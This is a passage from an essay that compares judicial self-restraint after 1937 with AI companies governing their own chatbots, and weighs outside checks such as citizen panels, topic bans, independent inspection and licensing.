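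Thayer's followers got their chance in 1937, when the Supreme Court officially began deferring to legislatures on most subjects and looking harder at laws only in exceptional situations. Moyn and Stern conclude from what followed that judicial self-restraint is too easily "followed rhetorically or thrown overboard". They think Thayer's rule made things worse by drawing Americans into an endless debate about how judges should behave, which postponed reform of the judges' power.

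The Court's history supports Thayer a little more than that. For nearly sixty years after 1937, the Court did not strike down a single regulation of private conduct as beyond Congress's power over commerce, which suggests that judges can restrain themselves for a long time. But this restraint began under outside pressure. Roosevelt had threatened to enlarge the Court, and by the end of 1941 he had appointed seven justices. The restraint ended in 1995, when a majority of the justices decided that a ban on guns near schools exceeded Congress's commerce power. The justices also decided for themselves when to make exceptions to restraint.

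AI companies are in a similar position. OpenAI writes the *Model Spec* and trains its models to follow it. Anyone at the company can propose changes, the public can send comments, and a group of staff from different departments gives final approval. In October 2026 OpenAI dropped instructions to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. It also began letting users override a principle about controlling side effects. These may be good decisions, but OpenAI needed nobody's consent to make them. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that this set of promises has not changed. OpenAI could still change it, and the promise addresses people who misuse a model but doesn't cover a public that slowly stops thinking because the model is useful.

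Companies also have a commercial reason to abandon restraint. Users rated conversations with Claude more highly when they involved handing over moral judgment, and Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that made them think. The Supreme Court has no competitor, but a chatbot that declines to answer can lose users to one that answers.

### Outside checks on AI developers

Supreme Court reformers have proposed fixed terms for justices, a supermajority requirement for striking down laws, and legislation barring the Court from ruling on some subjects. Canada's notwithstanding clause lets legislatures override certain rulings. All of these measures would limit judges whether or not they chose to restrain themselves. A legislature could impose a version of each on AI developers.

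A legislature could take away companies' power to decide which questions are open. For example, it could let a chatbot give a verdict on a value question only if at least ten members of a randomly chosen panel of twelve agreed that the answer was clear. The panel would allow the verdict about 98% of the time if 5% of the public dissented, about 56% if 20% dissented, and about 8% if 40% dissented. This requirement would stop a company from presenting its own politics as common sense, but it would not protect a small minority from everyone else. In 1958, such a panel would almost certainly have let a chatbot condemn interracial marriage, if everyone who did not approve of it had voted to condemn it. Discussion might have changed some members' minds, but the panel would still need a rule against verdicts that deny a group's equal standing.

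Barring chatbots from a subject altogether would be simpler. A law could forbid them to recommend candidates, though it would face a free-speech challenge in the United States. By Anthropic's figures, the law would affect about one conversation in 10,000.

Independent inspection would probably achieve more, because chatbots' answers, unlike courts' opinions, are private. Companies now report largely on themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards its own charter and includes a section on whether AI strengthens democracy. According to the foreword, nobody should have to take the progress "on faith", and the report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help choose its directors. An outside inspector would need access to representative conversations and the power to publish what it found. To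 address Thayer's worry, it would also have to test users' unaided judgment over a long period, because a chatbot could pass every test of balance while its users became steadily worse at deciding without it.

Professional regulation is another model. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises Anthropic for comparing Claude to professionals when there is "no license to revoke" and no body that bears the consequences of a bad decision. Licensing could make a company answer for dishonest or reckless advice. It is less suited to the harm Thayer warned of, because a citizen who has lost the habit of judging can't easily show a court or a licensing board when that happened or who caused it.

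Outside control is dangerous too, because a government that can punish a company for bias can define bias as disagreement with the government. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its efforts to make Claude politically even-handed while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". The inspector would therefore need to be independent of both ministers and companies, and critics would soon ask who checked the inspector, as they have long asked about judges.

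Even a well-designed check would do only part of what court reform does. When a court loses power over a subject, the question passes to a legislature, whose members have to vote on it in public. When a chatbot stops giving verdicts on assisted dying, the legal decision remains with voters and their representatives, as before, and a user can still copy an answer from a rival chatbot or a party leaflet. Users will practise judging only if someone asks them to, as courts do when they summon a jury.
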